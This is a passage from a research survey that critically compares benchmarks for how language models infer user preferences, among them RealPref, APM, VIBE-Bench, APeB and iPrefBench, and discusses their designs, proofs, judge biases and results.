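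The hints in RealPref are not hard to interpret in isolation. Guo and colleagues showed people only the relevant conversation and a multiple-choice question, and they chose correctly 98% of the time for stylistic expression and 96% for experience feedback. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, did almost as well. (It also got 56% right without seeing any conversation, so the options gave something away.)

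True-or-false questions are harder to guess. On preferences shown through experience feedback, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 95.2% when given only the relevant conversations, and 54.6% on true-or-false questions with no conversation. With the hints inside a 37,000-token history, GPT-5 mini scored 81.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 67.9% on a subset of the questions. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but much of the drop in scores seems to come from burying the evidence in a long history rather than from the evidence being indirect.

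Hints are probably harder to find as well as harder to interpret. A joke about treadmills has little in common with a question about staying active, so a search program may miss it. Experience feedback is also spread over two or three conversations, and a search may return only one. Guo and colleagues compared two ways of helping Qwen3-235B with a 142,000-token history. One searched for the five most similar exchanges. The other used Mem0, a memory system that extracts and stores information from conversations. These are the ratings for awareness:

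| Help given | Direct statement | Stylistic expression | Experience feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 4.45 | 3.89 | 3.70 |
| Mem0 | 4.48 | 4.22 | 4.29 |

The gap between direct statements and experience feedback was 0.75 points with search and 0.18 with Mem0. Qwen wrote the answers in both cases, so a fixed inability to follow hinted preferences can't explain the three-quarters of the gap that disappeared with Mem0. That part may still involve inference, because GPT-5 mini processed the conversations for Mem0 and may have turned scattered hints into plain statements before Qwen saw them.

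A statement also works partly as an instruction. An assistant can take "I avoid gyms" as a direction not to suggest gyms, but a story about a flash mob contains no such direction. A model may understand the story but not use it unprompted, the same failure that Zhao and colleagues found with stated preferences. The awareness rating also reserves high marks for answers that mention the preference, so an answer that recommends dancing without mentioning it may get little credit for using the hint.

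A fairer test of inference would give the model only the relevant conversations and a reminder to use them, then compare its performance on stated and hinted preferences. Varying the length of the history for both forms would show whether longer histories also reduce performance more for hints than for statements. Guo and colleagues varied length only for experience feedback, so their results can't answer that question.

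### Preferences the user never expressed

The remaining three preferences in each RealPref profile don't appear in the conversations in any form. The model has to infer them from the others. For example, one user prefers street food to fine dining and quirky guesthouses to hotel chains, and likes unconventional makeup. From these preferences, GPT-4.1 derived a dislike of formulaic blockbusters and a taste for experimental cinema.

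Models scored lower on preferences users had not expressed than on expressed ones. A reminder raised their scores on the unexpressed preferences. With it, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B scored higher on these than they had on expressed preferences without a reminder. The GPT-5 models also improved, but not enough to do the same.

This is closer to preference inference than interpreting a joke about treadmills, because the model has to apply the reason behind a preference in one area of life to another. But the ground truth is weaker. Guo and colleagues checked by hand that each new preference followed reasonably from the old ones, but many people who love street food also love blockbusters. A language model made each invented user's tastes consistent, so another language model may score well because it associates the same tastes with each other.

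## APM and VIBE-Bench: tests in which stereotypes about a user do not help

Jiang and colleagues found a gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical preferences in PersonaMem-v2, which suggests that stereotypes can raise a model's score. Stereotypes can also harm users. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that personalized models systematically left out useful options and amplified social stereotypes.

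Two benchmarks from 2026 are designed to keep stereotypes about a user from helping. APM (Arbitrary Preference Mapping) assigns preferences by a random rule, so a model can't predict them from prior assumptions about people. VIBE-Bench keeps a meaningful link between the person and the preference, but the two concern different subjects, such as personality and ways of coping with distress, so searching the user's history for text that resembles the request won't find the answer.

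### How APM assigns preferences

*APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) describes each simulated user by ten traits that show in how the user writes, such as enthusiasm or anxiety. In the main experiments, each user scores +1 or −1 on one trait and 0 on the rest. For example, an enthusiastic user scores +1 on enthusiasm, and a dry one scores −1. The paper also lists ten properties of a response, such as being persuasive or gentle.

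A matrix C turns traits into preferences. If the vector *a* holds a user's traits, then

p = C a

gives one number for each property of a response. A positive number means the user wants that property, and a negative one means they want a response without it. In the standard version, C links each trait to exactly one property, with a random plus or minus sign. Suppose one draw links enthusiasm to persuasiveness with a plus. Enthusiastic users then want persuasive responses and dry users want the reverse. The next draw might link enthusiasm to gentleness with a minus, so that enthusiastic users now want blunt responses. There are about 3.7 billion possible rules of this kind, and the main results are averages over ten random draws.

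The history contains only the user's own prompts, normally two. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b writes them by rephrasing ordinary prompts from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, to show the trait. The rephrased prompts show it openly. The phrase "nervous about" is over 6,000 times as common in the prompts of anxious users as in those of users to whom the trait doesn't apply. Some other traits are harder to tell apart. For example, "provide concise" is typical of both "transactional" and "highly constrained" users.

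The same model then acts as the judge. It rates each response from 1 to 10 on every property, without learning what the user wants. The reward for a response *y* combines these ratings with the hidden preferences:

r = Σ_j p_j × J_j(y)

where J_j(y) is the judge's rating of the response on property *j*.

### Why the judge doesn't rate personalization directly

It would be simpler to describe the user to the judge and ask how well the response suits them. Spohn and colleagues tested this with 100 prompts. Qwen-3.5-27B answered each one normally, and then again with an instruction to write as if it knew the user well, although it had no information about anybody. When the judge compared these responses with a description of an invented person, the average personalization score rose from 0.81 to 1.78. (The scale supposedly ran from 1 to 10, so the judge must sometimes have given scores below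 the minimum.)

The effect was far larger when the judge had no description of the user. The personalization score rose from 1.90 to 8.89, even though the judge's rating of overall quality fell from 8.06 to 6.46. The judge also confused personalization with quality. A Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters scored lower on personalization than the much larger one, though neither had any information about the user.

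APM therefore asks the judge narrower questions, such as how persuasive a response is. The hidden rule decides whether the user wants that.

### Why a model that ignores the user averages zero

A judge can still be biased when it answers a narrow question. Suppose it gives every response 7 points for persuasiveness. The reward is +7 in a draw where the user wants persuasive responses and −7 in a draw where the same user dislikes them, so the two cancel. If the judge gave every response 3 points, the rewards would be +3 and −3, which also cancel.

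The general proof follows the same idea. Substituting p = C a into the reward gives

r = Σ_j Σ_i C_ji × a_i × J_j(y)

where C_ji is the entry that links trait *i* to property *j*. The proof then has three steps:

1. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so each term can be averaged separately.
2. The random draw of C doesn't depend on the user, the prompt or the response. The average of each term is therefore the average of C_ji multiplied by the average of a_i × J_j(y).
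3. Plus and minus signs are equally likely, so the average of C_ji is 0. Each term is then 0, whatever the judge's ratings are.

This holds on average over many draws. In any single draw, a model that always writes persuasively may do well or badly by luck, so the experiments need several draws.

Spohn and colleagues also prove that a model without personalization wins half its comparisons with another such model, if a tie counts as half a win. This requires the preferences and their exact opposites to be equally likely, which random signs ensure. An average of zero would not be enough. If an entry of C were +3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise, its average would be 0, but the more persuasive response would lose three times out of four. In practice, Qwen without personalization had a win/loss ratio of 1.04 against itself, with a standard deviation of 0.08 across draws.

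Besides a biased judge, the proof rules out two ways a model could exploit the user's style. The new prompt is also in that style, so a model could copy it and answer an enthusiastic question enthusiastically. It could also assume that anxious people like gentle answers. Neither strategy raises the model's score on average, because under the random rule each is as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

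However, the proof doesn't show that the judge is accurate. If gpt-oss-120b wrongly rated text as more persuasive when it had exclamation marks, a method trained on its ratings could score well by learning to add them. Spohn and colleagues chose this judge partly because its ratings for following a property and for avoiding it were consistent with each other. That is a useful check, but it doesn't show whether people would give similar ratings.

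### What the methods scored

The most successful method, called routing, uses a small classifier to predict the user's preference. For each of 4,000 training users, another model writes two responses per property, one that follows it and one that avoids it, for a total of 20. A simulated user scores them all according to its hidden preferences. The property with the largest gap between its two scores becomes that user's label, and the classifier learns to predict the label from the user's prompts. For a new user, the classifier might predict "persuasive, yes", which the system turns into an instruction for Qwen.

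The retrieval methods look for the three training users who most resemble the new one, whereas LaMP's search the user's own past items. They then show Qwen either those three users' best- and worst-rated responses or summaries of what they liked. The table compares each method with Qwen's ordinary responses for 1,000 test users. Ties don't count, and the gain is in points on the judge's scale.

| Method | Win/loss ratio | Approximate share won | Average gain |
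|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 1.04 | 51% | 0.02 |
| Retrieval, example responses | 1.17 | 54% | 0.22 |
| Retrieval, summaries | 1.16 | 54% | 0.26 |
| Routing | 1.79 | 64% | 1.11 |
| True preference given | 2.88 | 74% | 1.93 |

Qwen lost about a quarter of the comparisons even when the system gave it the true preference. Some requests are short factual questions that leave little room for a different style, and an ordinary response sometimes suits the user by chance.

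Longer histories greatly improved routing, whose win/loss ratio rose from 1.52 with one prompt to 1.79 with two and 2.21 with four. The average gain rose from 0.76 to 1.50, closing nearly two-thirds of the gap to the score with the true preference. Retrieval with summaries improved from 1.03 to 1.23, while retrieval with example responses barely changed. Spohn and colleagues suggest that the search program they used responds more to a prompt's topic than to its style, so they also tried searching by summaries of style.

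On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, routing reached a ratio of 1.40 and retrieval had no effect. A third method, which trains the model to use a numerical summary of the user's prompts, didn't help Llama either.

Routing also lowered Qwen's accuracy from 92.9% to 78.8% on the age questions in BBQ, a test of whether models rely on social stereotypes. Spohn and colleagues describe routing's side effects as generally small, but this 14-point drop is large. It is also awkward for a method that did well on tests where stereotypes did not help.

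### What a good APM score measures

APM's abstract presents the benchmark as a test of inferring preferences from conversation history. But the prompts in the history contain no reaction to any response, so they can't reveal the rule. For example, "I'm thrilled to learn about volcanoes" shows that a user is enthusiastic, but whether enthusiastic users want persuasive or unpersuasive answers is drawn at random, and a model can learn this only from feedback on other users.

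The proof applies to any model that hasn't had this feedback, even one that reads the history perfectly. Its response would depend on the user's traits but not on C, so its average reward on APM would still be zero.

The score therefore depends on both recognising a trait in someone's writing and learning what people with that trait want. Each user has one active trait, in one of two directions, so there are only 20 kinds of user. If the kinds are equally common, the 4,000 training users include about 200 of each. This makes the task closer to learning the preferences of 20 groups than to getting to know an individual.

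With histories of the same length, increasing the number of training users from 500 to 4,000 raised routing's ratio from 1.23 to 1.79. Training the classifier to predict all 20 scores instead of one label raised the ratio further, to 1.90. So part of the gap to the true preference came from how the system learned from feedback, and the rest may have come from failing to recognise traits in two short prompts.

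Two extra conditions would separate these causes. One would give the model each user's trait, so that it only had to learn the rule, and the other would give it the rule, so that it only had to recognise the trait. The published comparison gives the model the final preference, which removes both difficulties.

APM would also fail the strictest form of the other-user control. Swapping one enthusiastic user's history for another's would not change the right answer, because users with the same traits have exactly the same preferences. The random rule prevents a model from using familiar stereotypes, but the model still has to learn a generalisation about a group.

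### Real preferences are not random

Some links between traits and tastes are real, and an assistant may reasonably use them until it knows more about the user. In *Personality Matters*, Yunusov, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 32 students work with either GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 without knowing which. Among students a personality test classed as "rationals", GPT-4 averaged 4.3 out of 5 for helpfulness and Claude averaged 3.7. Among "idealists", GPT-4 averaged 3.6 and Claude 4.4. Across all the students, the two models' ratings were almost the same. This evidence is only suggestive, since each student used one model and each personality group's average for a model comes from four people.

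People also share many preferences, such as for a clear structure. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models, which score responses by how much people would like them. Because of these shared preferences, the models chose the right response for a user 70% to 75% of the time without seeing the user's profile. APM removes this advantage by making every preference as likely as its opposite. This makes its baseline easier to interpret, but a high score is weak evidence of how much an assistant would improve on a response that already suits most people.

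Success with artificial preferences also does not guarantee success with real ones. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) tested a method for learning how individual users' preferences differ. The method recovered preferences that the researchers had planted in data from PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on chatbot responses. On the original PRISM data, the user-specific part of the method did not reliably improve predictions. Since the method could find the planted differences, this result may mean that real differences are weaker or take a form the method does not look for. Routing could likewise work on APM but fail with real preferences.

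### VIBE-Bench: a history about one thing and a request about another

*VIBE-BENCH* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes a different criticism of existing tests, which is that a program can sometimes find the evidence by searching for text related to the question. (Yiwen Jiang, the first author, is not the Jiang of PersonaMem-v2.) In PersonaMem-v2, for example, a remark about oat milk helps with a question about dinner, and a search might find the remark because both concern food. VIBE-Bench is designed to prevent this by putting the evidence and the preference in what its designers call different concept spaces.

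Its first task links personality to ways of coping with distress. Suppose a bus mechanic tells a chatbot about checking every bolt twice and keeping a handwritten log of repairs (an invented example). These habits suggest conscientiousness, one of the "Big Five" traits that psychologists use to describe personality. Later the mechanic describes a quarrel with a brother and needs help calming down. Nothing in the earlier conversation concerns quarrels or coping, so the model has to infer the trait, work out which coping strategies go with it, choose one that fits the quarrel, and use it in a supportive reply.

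The histories and answers are synthetic. Jiang, Deng and colleagues create 3,504 personas, four for each of 876 occupations in a US Department of Labor database. Each persona has one strong Big Five trait and one or two weak ones. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini write events from the persona's work and leisure, drawing on items from personality questionnaires, and GPT-5-mini turns the events into conversations with a chatbot. A user's history contains two to four conversations. GPT-5-mini then writes a distressing event and chooses the correct answer, a coping strategy from a fixed list for the persona's strong trait.

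The history had almost no similarity in meaning to either the request or the answer, as measured by BERTScore. Three annotators also tried to recover the personas' attributes from all 128 test histories and confirmed that the histories were informative. The researchers then corrected six ambiguous passages.

The second task asks whether a user's hobbies match their job. It uses a scheme by the psychologist John Holland that divides jobs and interests into six types, such as artistic and conventional. A bookkeeper who catalogues stamps for fun would probably be a match, and one who paints would not. Half the personas for each occupation match, so a model that assumes people's hobbies resemble their work is right only 50% of the time. But the model only has to compare two facts about the user, not infer what the user wants.

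### Where the right coping strategy comes from

For the first task, the main source for the link between personality and coping is Barańczuk's meta-analysis of 132 studies. *Personality traits and emotion regulation* (Hughes, Kratsiotis and colleagues, 2020) lists its correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Neuroticism, the tendency to experience negative emotions, correlates at 0.31 with avoiding distressing situations. Openness correlates at 0.20 with reappraisal, which means thinking about a situation differently.

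Correlations of this size predict little about one person. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.31 means that about 60% of people with above-average neuroticism are also above average in avoidance, where 50% would mean no link. For openness and reappraisal, the figure is about 56%. VIBE-Bench turns these tendencies into fixed lists that assign neurotic users only avoidance or suppression.

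Some of the links are even weaker. For 199 personas, the right answer pairs openness with acceptance, but Hughes and colleagues list a correlation of 0.02 between them. For another 1,165 personas, a third of the total, the right answer is social support or distraction, and neither is among the eight strategies in their table. Other research may support those pairings. Jiang, Deng and colleagues describe the whole mapping as deliberately human-designed, to keep it clean and unambiguous.

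The correlations also describe what people tend to do, which may differ from what they want an assistant to suggest or what would help them. Hughes and colleagues describe neurotic people's strategies as maladaptive. In VIBE-Bench, a reply that encourages a neurotic user to see the situation differently counts as wrong, while one that helps them avoid it or push it out of mind may count as right. About a fifth of the personas are neurotic. Jiang, Deng and colleagues prohibit using the data for real emotional guidance and warn that such mappings should never override what a user says directly.

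### What VIBE-Bench found about searching by similarity

The table gives each method's average score across six models. The models that Jiang, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned were mostly smaller than those they only prompted, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

| Method | Right coping strategy | Right about job and hobbies | Word overlap with reference reply (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
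| No history | 21.5% | 50.0% | 0.175 |
| Full history | 18.4% | 60.8% | 0.170 |
| Summary of the user | 24.2% | 62.2% | 0.176 |
| Search by shared words | 21.5% | 55.5% | 0.175 |
| Search by meaning | 22.7% | 55.7% | 0.175 |
| Fine-tuning | 18.0% | 84.0% | 0.267 |

Compared with giving the model no history, searching the history by shared words did not change the average score for choosing a strategy, and searching by meaning raised it by about one point. This fits the design, because the mechanic's repair log is unrelated to a family quarrel. Both kinds of search helped a little with jobs and hobbies, but less than giving the model the full history or a summary.

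The scores for coping strategies are so low that the differences between them mean little. Social support is the right answer for 883 of the 3,504 personas, so a model that always recommended it would score about 25% across the whole dataset, more than any method's average. The test set has only 128 items, and each model gets three or four more right with a summary of the history than with no history.

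Fine-tuning produced the replies closest in wording to the reference, but they used the right strategy least often. The models had learned how GPT-5-mini writes a supportive message, but not which strategy to use for whom. LaMP's writing tasks are scored only on word overlap, so fine-tuning would have looked like an improvement by that measure.

Misreading the user's personality was not the main cause of the failure. When Jiang, Deng and colleagues fine-tuned two models to identify the user's strong trait, both were right more than 96% of the time. Stating the trait outright in the coping task raised the fine-tuned models' accuracy only from 18–19% to 21–22%. A table listing the most common strategy for each trait would be right for about 52% of all personas, so the models hadn't learned even these associations from 2,532 training examples.

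The designers conclude that the main difficulty is learning the link between traits and strategies. Their tests suggest that models also have difficulty with the final step, choosing which of the trait's strategies suits the event. When the designers removed this step, accuracy rose to 45% and 58% for the two models, even though the models still had to infer the trait. That choice depends on how GPT-5-mini matched strategies to events and has little to do with the user. When the training data included worked reasoning that named the trait and its strategies, accuracy on the original task rose by 44 points. Similar training could presumably teach a model any other mapping between traits and strategies, whether or not that mapping is correct.

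Fine-tuning worked much better on jobs and hobbies, and Jiang, Deng and colleagues ran a control to see whether the models were exploiting accidental patterns in the text. They shuffled the histories among users, kept the original labels and trained two models again. Accuracy fell from 81% to 52% for one model and from 85% to 48% for the other, which is about chance. This shows that the models needed the right history, but not what they used in it, because the job and the hobbies both appear there. If GPT-5-mini wrote about mismatched hobbies slightly differently, shuffling would have destroyed that clue along with the legitimate evidence.

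### A random rule or a real regularity

Knowing what anxious people usually like does not help a model on APM. Knowledge about groups does help on VIBE-Bench, because the correct answers are themselves generalizations about groups, taken from psychology instead of everyday stereotypes. A model that knew the research and the dataset's simplified version of it could do well without any training on other users, but a model that treated each person as an exception to the averages would do badly.

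This makes VIBE-Bench more realistic in one respect, since assistants often have to rely on general knowledge with a new user. But it can't distinguish a model that understands this user from one that has learned what personality types tend to prefer. Running the same test with the links between traits and strategies randomly reassigned would show how much of a model's score came from prior knowledge of psychology. APM avoids that ambiguity, but its preferences are less realistic because no real group of people is known to have them.

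Neither benchmark lets users show through their reactions that they differ from others with the same trait. Users can do this in a task from Qiu and colleagues, which *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) also uses. An assistant recommends flights to a user who gives hidden weights to price, duration, departure time and number of stops. After each round, the assistant sees which flight the user liked best and can update its estimate of the weights. If a user keeps paying extra to avoid a stopover, the assistant can learn this preference from the choices alone, even if nobody else shares it.

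## APeB: recorded shopping behaviour as evidence of preference

*APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses online shops' long records of real purchases to test whether language models can work out which product a particular person will buy. (Garry Yang, the first author, is not the Yang of Reglos.) The right answer comes from a real person's choice rather than an invented persona or a random rule. However, people buy things for many reasons, and a lasting preference is only one of them.

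### From a shopping log to a test item

APeB's data come from a platform where people mostly scroll through short videos and livestreams but can also search for products and buy them. The benchmark has 5,648 test items, one per user. Each item centres on a shopping session that starts with a search and ends with a purchase within 30 minutes. The user's history covers the 60 days before that search and contains an average of 187 records, 82 about products (views, likes, additions to the cart and orders) and 105 about videos or livestreams.

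Yang and colleagues kept only sessions in which the user seems to have thought about the purchase. The user had to search at least twice, look at ten or more products, videos or livestreams, and pass over at least nine products in the same category as the one they bought.

Each session supplies a vague and an explicit version of the request. The vague version is the earliest search that fits the eventual purchase, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day). The explicit version is the last search before the purchase that names the product's type or features, such as "oversized long-sleeve". GPT-4.1 selected both searches, and its selections matched human annotators' choices in 93 of 100 sessions.

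The model gets the history, one of the two requests and the products the user looked at during the session, about 14 on average. It then ranks its top five. Only the product the user ordered counts as correct, not those the user just viewed, liked or put in the cart. Hit@1 is the share of test items for which the model ranks the purchase first, and Hit@5 is the share for which it ranks the purchase in the top five. Random guessing would score about 7% on Hit@1 and 35% on Hit@5.

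### Planning and action in one search

One user first searched for "cloves, rosemary for haircare". This person might have wanted a shampoo, an oil, or raw ingredients for a home-made rinse.

In the planning stage, the model predicts which product the user wants, selects the relevant records and lists the user's preferences with the records that support each one. For example, a video about thinning hair and two orders for ready-made serums (invented details) would point to a finished product for hair growth. One system that Yang and colleagues tested used the real history to rewrite the search as "rosemary hair growth oil", the type of product the user later bought. Methods that took the search literally favoured raw rosemary and cloves.

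In the action stage, the model compares the products and ranks five of them, giving reasons. If the user wants a hair oil and most of the alternatives are also hair oils, the model has to choose between them on details such as size, ingredients and price.

### Results with and without the history

These are the Hit@1 scores for models that answered in a single step. UniSAR is a specialised recommender system that Yang and colleagues trained on past searches and purchases.

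| Model | Vague request, no history | Vague request, history | Explicit request, no history | Explicit request, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 21.2% | 22.7% | 30.4% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.2% | 24.2% | 31.9% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.8% | 25.6% | 33.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | – | 24.9% | – | 37.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 24.1% | – | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 25.4% | – | 37.2% |
| UniSAR | 14.1% | 25.9% | 18.3% | 29.2% |

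With a vague request, the user's shopping history added at most two points to the language models' scores. GPT-5.2 achieved about nine-tenths of its advantage over random guessing without any information about the user. Surprisingly, the history helped more with explicit requests, adding four to five points. UniSAR gained far more from the history, so the records contain usable evidence.

GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models may be no better at using this kind of evidence, or most of these purchases may be impossible to predict. On 100 of the sessions, human evaluators ranked the purchased item first 34% of the time with the vague request and 40% with the explicit one, compared with 25% and 38% for GPT-5.2. The sample is small, but people did better than GPT-5.2 with vague requests. They still failed to rank the purchased item first about two-thirds of the time.

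The history appears much more useful in a different test. Yang and colleagues showed models the purchased product beside one rejected product and asked which the user had bought. GPT-5.2 was right 70.8% of the time with only the request, 68.1% with a history of the same length from another user, and 83.1% with the user's own history. That improvement would move the purchase from about fifth place to about third in a list of 14 products, which wouldn't change Hit@1. The comparison is rough because the models saw more product details in the paired test than in the main one.

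The other user was not chosen for similar tastes, so some of the gain may be topical. A model can also take a shortcut by recommending what the user has bought before. Users placed an average of 18 orders in the 60 days, and the filters that Yang and colleagues describe don't remove previously bought products or brands. Recommending the same shampoo again may be right, but it requires very little inference about the user's preferences.

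### Which stage fails more

Yang and colleagues conclude that planning is the main weakness. They had three LLM judges score the models' intermediate steps. Scores for understanding the request fell sharply when it was vague, and scores for extracting preferences from the user's history were low even when the request was explicit. Agents that could search the records for more detail had the same trouble. On vague requests, the judges gave the agents' searches of the user's history 49 out of 100 for usefulness, compared with 68 for their product searches.

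The judges assessed these steps against a statement of the user's goal that GPT-4.1 wrote after seeing the whole session, including the purchase. A reasonable plan that led to a different product could therefore score badly.

The Hit@1 scores only partly support the conclusion. When the alternatives were random products instead of ones the user had looked at, GPT-5.2 identified the purchase from the vague request 95.9% of the time, so it evidently understood roughly what kind of product the user wanted. The explicit request is in the user's own words after some browsing, which leaves the model much less to plan, yet GPT-5.2 still missed 63% of purchases with it.

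Attempts to repair the planning stage also had small effects. Rewriting the vague request using the history, as in the rosemary example, raised Hit@1 by 1.7 points on average. Replacing the raw history with a list of preferences that GPT-5.2 extracted raised it by 1.2 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 1.9 for Qwen3, and made no difference for GPT-5.2. Either the list left out what mattered, or the models couldn't use it to tell similar products apart. So vague requests hurt planning, but most errors remain even after the user has said what kind of product they want.

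### What a purchase proves

A purchase is better evidence of preference than a language model's opinion of what an invented user would like, because the person whose preference is in question chose the product and paid for it. A test based on purchases also requires the model to predict a choice, whereas LaMP's rating task gives the model the customer's own review of the product.

But a purchase can mislead in both directions. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, point out that the buyer may have wanted a gift for somebody else or been disappointed with the product. Someone who doesn't buy a product may not know that it exists, or may be unable to afford it or find it in stock. Their recommender system therefore separates preference from confidence. If *r* is the number of times a user bought an item, the system sets the preference to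 1 when *r* is above zero and to 0 otherwise, and weights it by

confidence = 1 + 40 × r

One purchase gets a weight of 41 and an item the user never bought gets a weight of 1, so not buying something counts as very weak evidence of dislike. Under Hit@1, by contrast, a product the user nearly bought is as wrong as one they hated. Hit@5 is less strict, and GPT-5.2 scored 78% on it with vague requests.

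Yang and colleagues acknowledge that stock, the order of products and other effects of the platform influence purchases. One safeguard is that every alternative is a product the user looked at, so they can't have passed it over because they didn't know about it. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) gives some support for this design. In a field experiment at the travel site Expedia, the order of the results changed which offers people looked at, but not which they bought among those they had looked at. This may not hold on a platform where a livestream host is urging viewers to buy. Even if it does, the user may never have seen the product they would have liked best.

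APeB also tests the role of price. In the paired test, GPT-5.2 was right 83.1% of the time with full product details, 81.8% without price, promotions and delivery terms, and 58.2% with only those three, where guessing would give 50%. So the model doesn't depend much on price, although the buyer may have. Someone who always takes the cheapest option will have a history full of budget brands, and a model can recognise another budget brand without seeing its price.

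None of these checks shows whether the user was happy with the purchase. The National Retail Federation's *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* estimated that customers would return 19.3% of online sales that year. Yang and colleagues don't describe removing returned orders, so a shopper who sends the hair oil back may still count as having preferred it. Measuring satisfaction would require asking buyers, just as some benchmarks ask users to judge outputs.

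Views and clicks are weaker evidence than purchases, and they make up most of the history. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated interests of 698 news readers with what they clicked. For 77% of readers, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests, but the overlap between stated interests and all the top clicked categories averaged only 0.23 (shared categories divided by all the categories in either set). Both records may be faulty, since people also leave things out when they list their interests.

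Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that people often do things they don't want to do. A party guest who empties a bowl of crisps may be hoping that the host won't refill it. In their model of a video feed, if an item appeals to the user's impulsive side, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective side decides whether to leave. More impulsive appeal therefore makes sessions longer, even if the reflective side gains nothing from them.

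This matters for APeB because Yang and colleagues select up to 60 records for the prompt partly by how long the user spent on each. Orders rank above cart additions, likes and views, but among records of the same type and category, those the user spent longer on rank higher. The requirement of long comparison before a purchase probably excludes the quickest impulse buys from the ground truth, but it doesn't filter out long livestream viewing that the user later regretted.

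### iPrefBench: behaviour written to reveal a preference

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids these uncertainties by inventing both the user and the behaviour. It tests agents that operate a simulated iPhone for one persona, Jordan Avery, whose history contains 3,051 events across 26 apps. Coding agents extracted a profile of 92 entries from the app data, and people checked it against the events. The tested agent sees the events but not the profile.

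Each of the 130 tasks leaves out some details. If Avery says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can infer the restaurant from past reservations but has to ask about the time and the number of guests. Human reviewers decided which details the agent could infer and which it had to ask about. Where the evidence for a preference was weak or mixed, they changed the data to make the preference clear.

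An LLM judge then checks the agent's work against a rubric. Some criteria cover the operation, such as making a reservation, and others cover the choices that depend on Avery. A task succeeds only if the agent meets every criterion.

| Agent | Operations completed | Inferable details right | Details to ask about right | Successful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 47.7% |
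| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 39.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 26.2% |

The agents did worst on details they should have asked about, mainly because they seldom asked. When Ning and colleagues added a step for asking questions before the task began, Claude Sonnet 5's score on those details rose from 41.5% to 82.0%, while its score on details it could infer stayed the same. Many of its extra questions were unnecessary.

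History helped far more in this benchmark than in APeB's main test. Qwen3.8-27B got 35% of the inferable details right with no history and 63% with the 50 most relevant events. The two benchmarks score different things, but a large part of the contrast probably comes from the reviewers' work on the data, which made Avery's habits clear. Real shoppers' records don't necessarily show such clear habits. Agents still made mistakes when a habit had changed. When asked to start recording Avery's usual morning workout, one agent chose a run, although Avery had switched to cycling in the past month.

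To validate the judge, two annotators each checked 50 of the agents' attempts. They agreed with it on 95.7% of criteria, compared with about 61% expected by chance, giving a kappa of 0.89. This is good evidence that the judge applied the rubric correctly, but not that the rubric reflects what a user wants, because the judge was told to assess preferences strictly against the profile.

The rubric could be wrong about one of the published errors. An agent booked a Japanese restaurant and left the seating preference blank. Ning and colleagues count this as a missed inference because Avery typically sits at the bar in such places. But the earlier bookings they quote were all for two people, and this dinner was for three, who might well prefer a table.

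## Re-Centering Humans and AlpsBench: real conversations labelled by other people

Unlike iPrefBench's edited records, real conversations with a chatbot don't necessarily show clear preferences, and the users are no longer available to say what they wanted. Two studies therefore use other people's judgement, and both start from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, asked raters to check a model's work at each step from conversation to response. Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AlpsBench*, asked annotators to correct an answer key that language models had drafted.

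### Fifty users and three raters

Zhang and colleagues divide personalization into three stages. The model first extracts lasting attributes of the user from old conversations, such as "prefers bullet points" or "is a Java developer". It then picks the attributes that are relevant to a new request, and finally writes a response that uses them.

WildChat has no user accounts, so the researchers grouped conversations by scrambled internet address. This is approximate because a family or office may share an address. Removing automated and light users left 16,573 histories in English. The final dataset has 50 users and 550 conversations, although the paper's description of the rating work lists 47 real users, plus 30 invented ones for comparison.

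The same three people, recruited online, made all of the judgments: 5,949 about extracted attributes, 11,919 about relevance and 1,101 about responses.

### Reading too much into a conversation

For the first stage, Llama 3.3 70B listed each user's attributes and gave each a confidence score between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues dropped those below 0.4 and merged duplicates. The raters then marked each remaining attribute as making sense, possible or not making sense. They also rated attributes from three synthetic datasets: CUPID, PrefEval and PersonaLens.

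The share of attributes that raters doubted or rejected was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 work out the likely reason for each of 1,225 questioned attributes:

| Problem | Share | Example or description |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation | 53.9% | "Is learning French", from one translation request |
| Missing evidence | 20.3% | The excerpt doesn't support the attribute |
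| Confusing the task with the user | 16.1% | "Has five years of marketing experience", from a fictional cover letter |
| Not meaningful on its own | 6.0% | Describes only the current task |
| Other | 3.7% | – |

These reasons are GPT-5.4's guesses about what the raters were thinking, and 29% of the questioned attributes came from the synthetic conversations.

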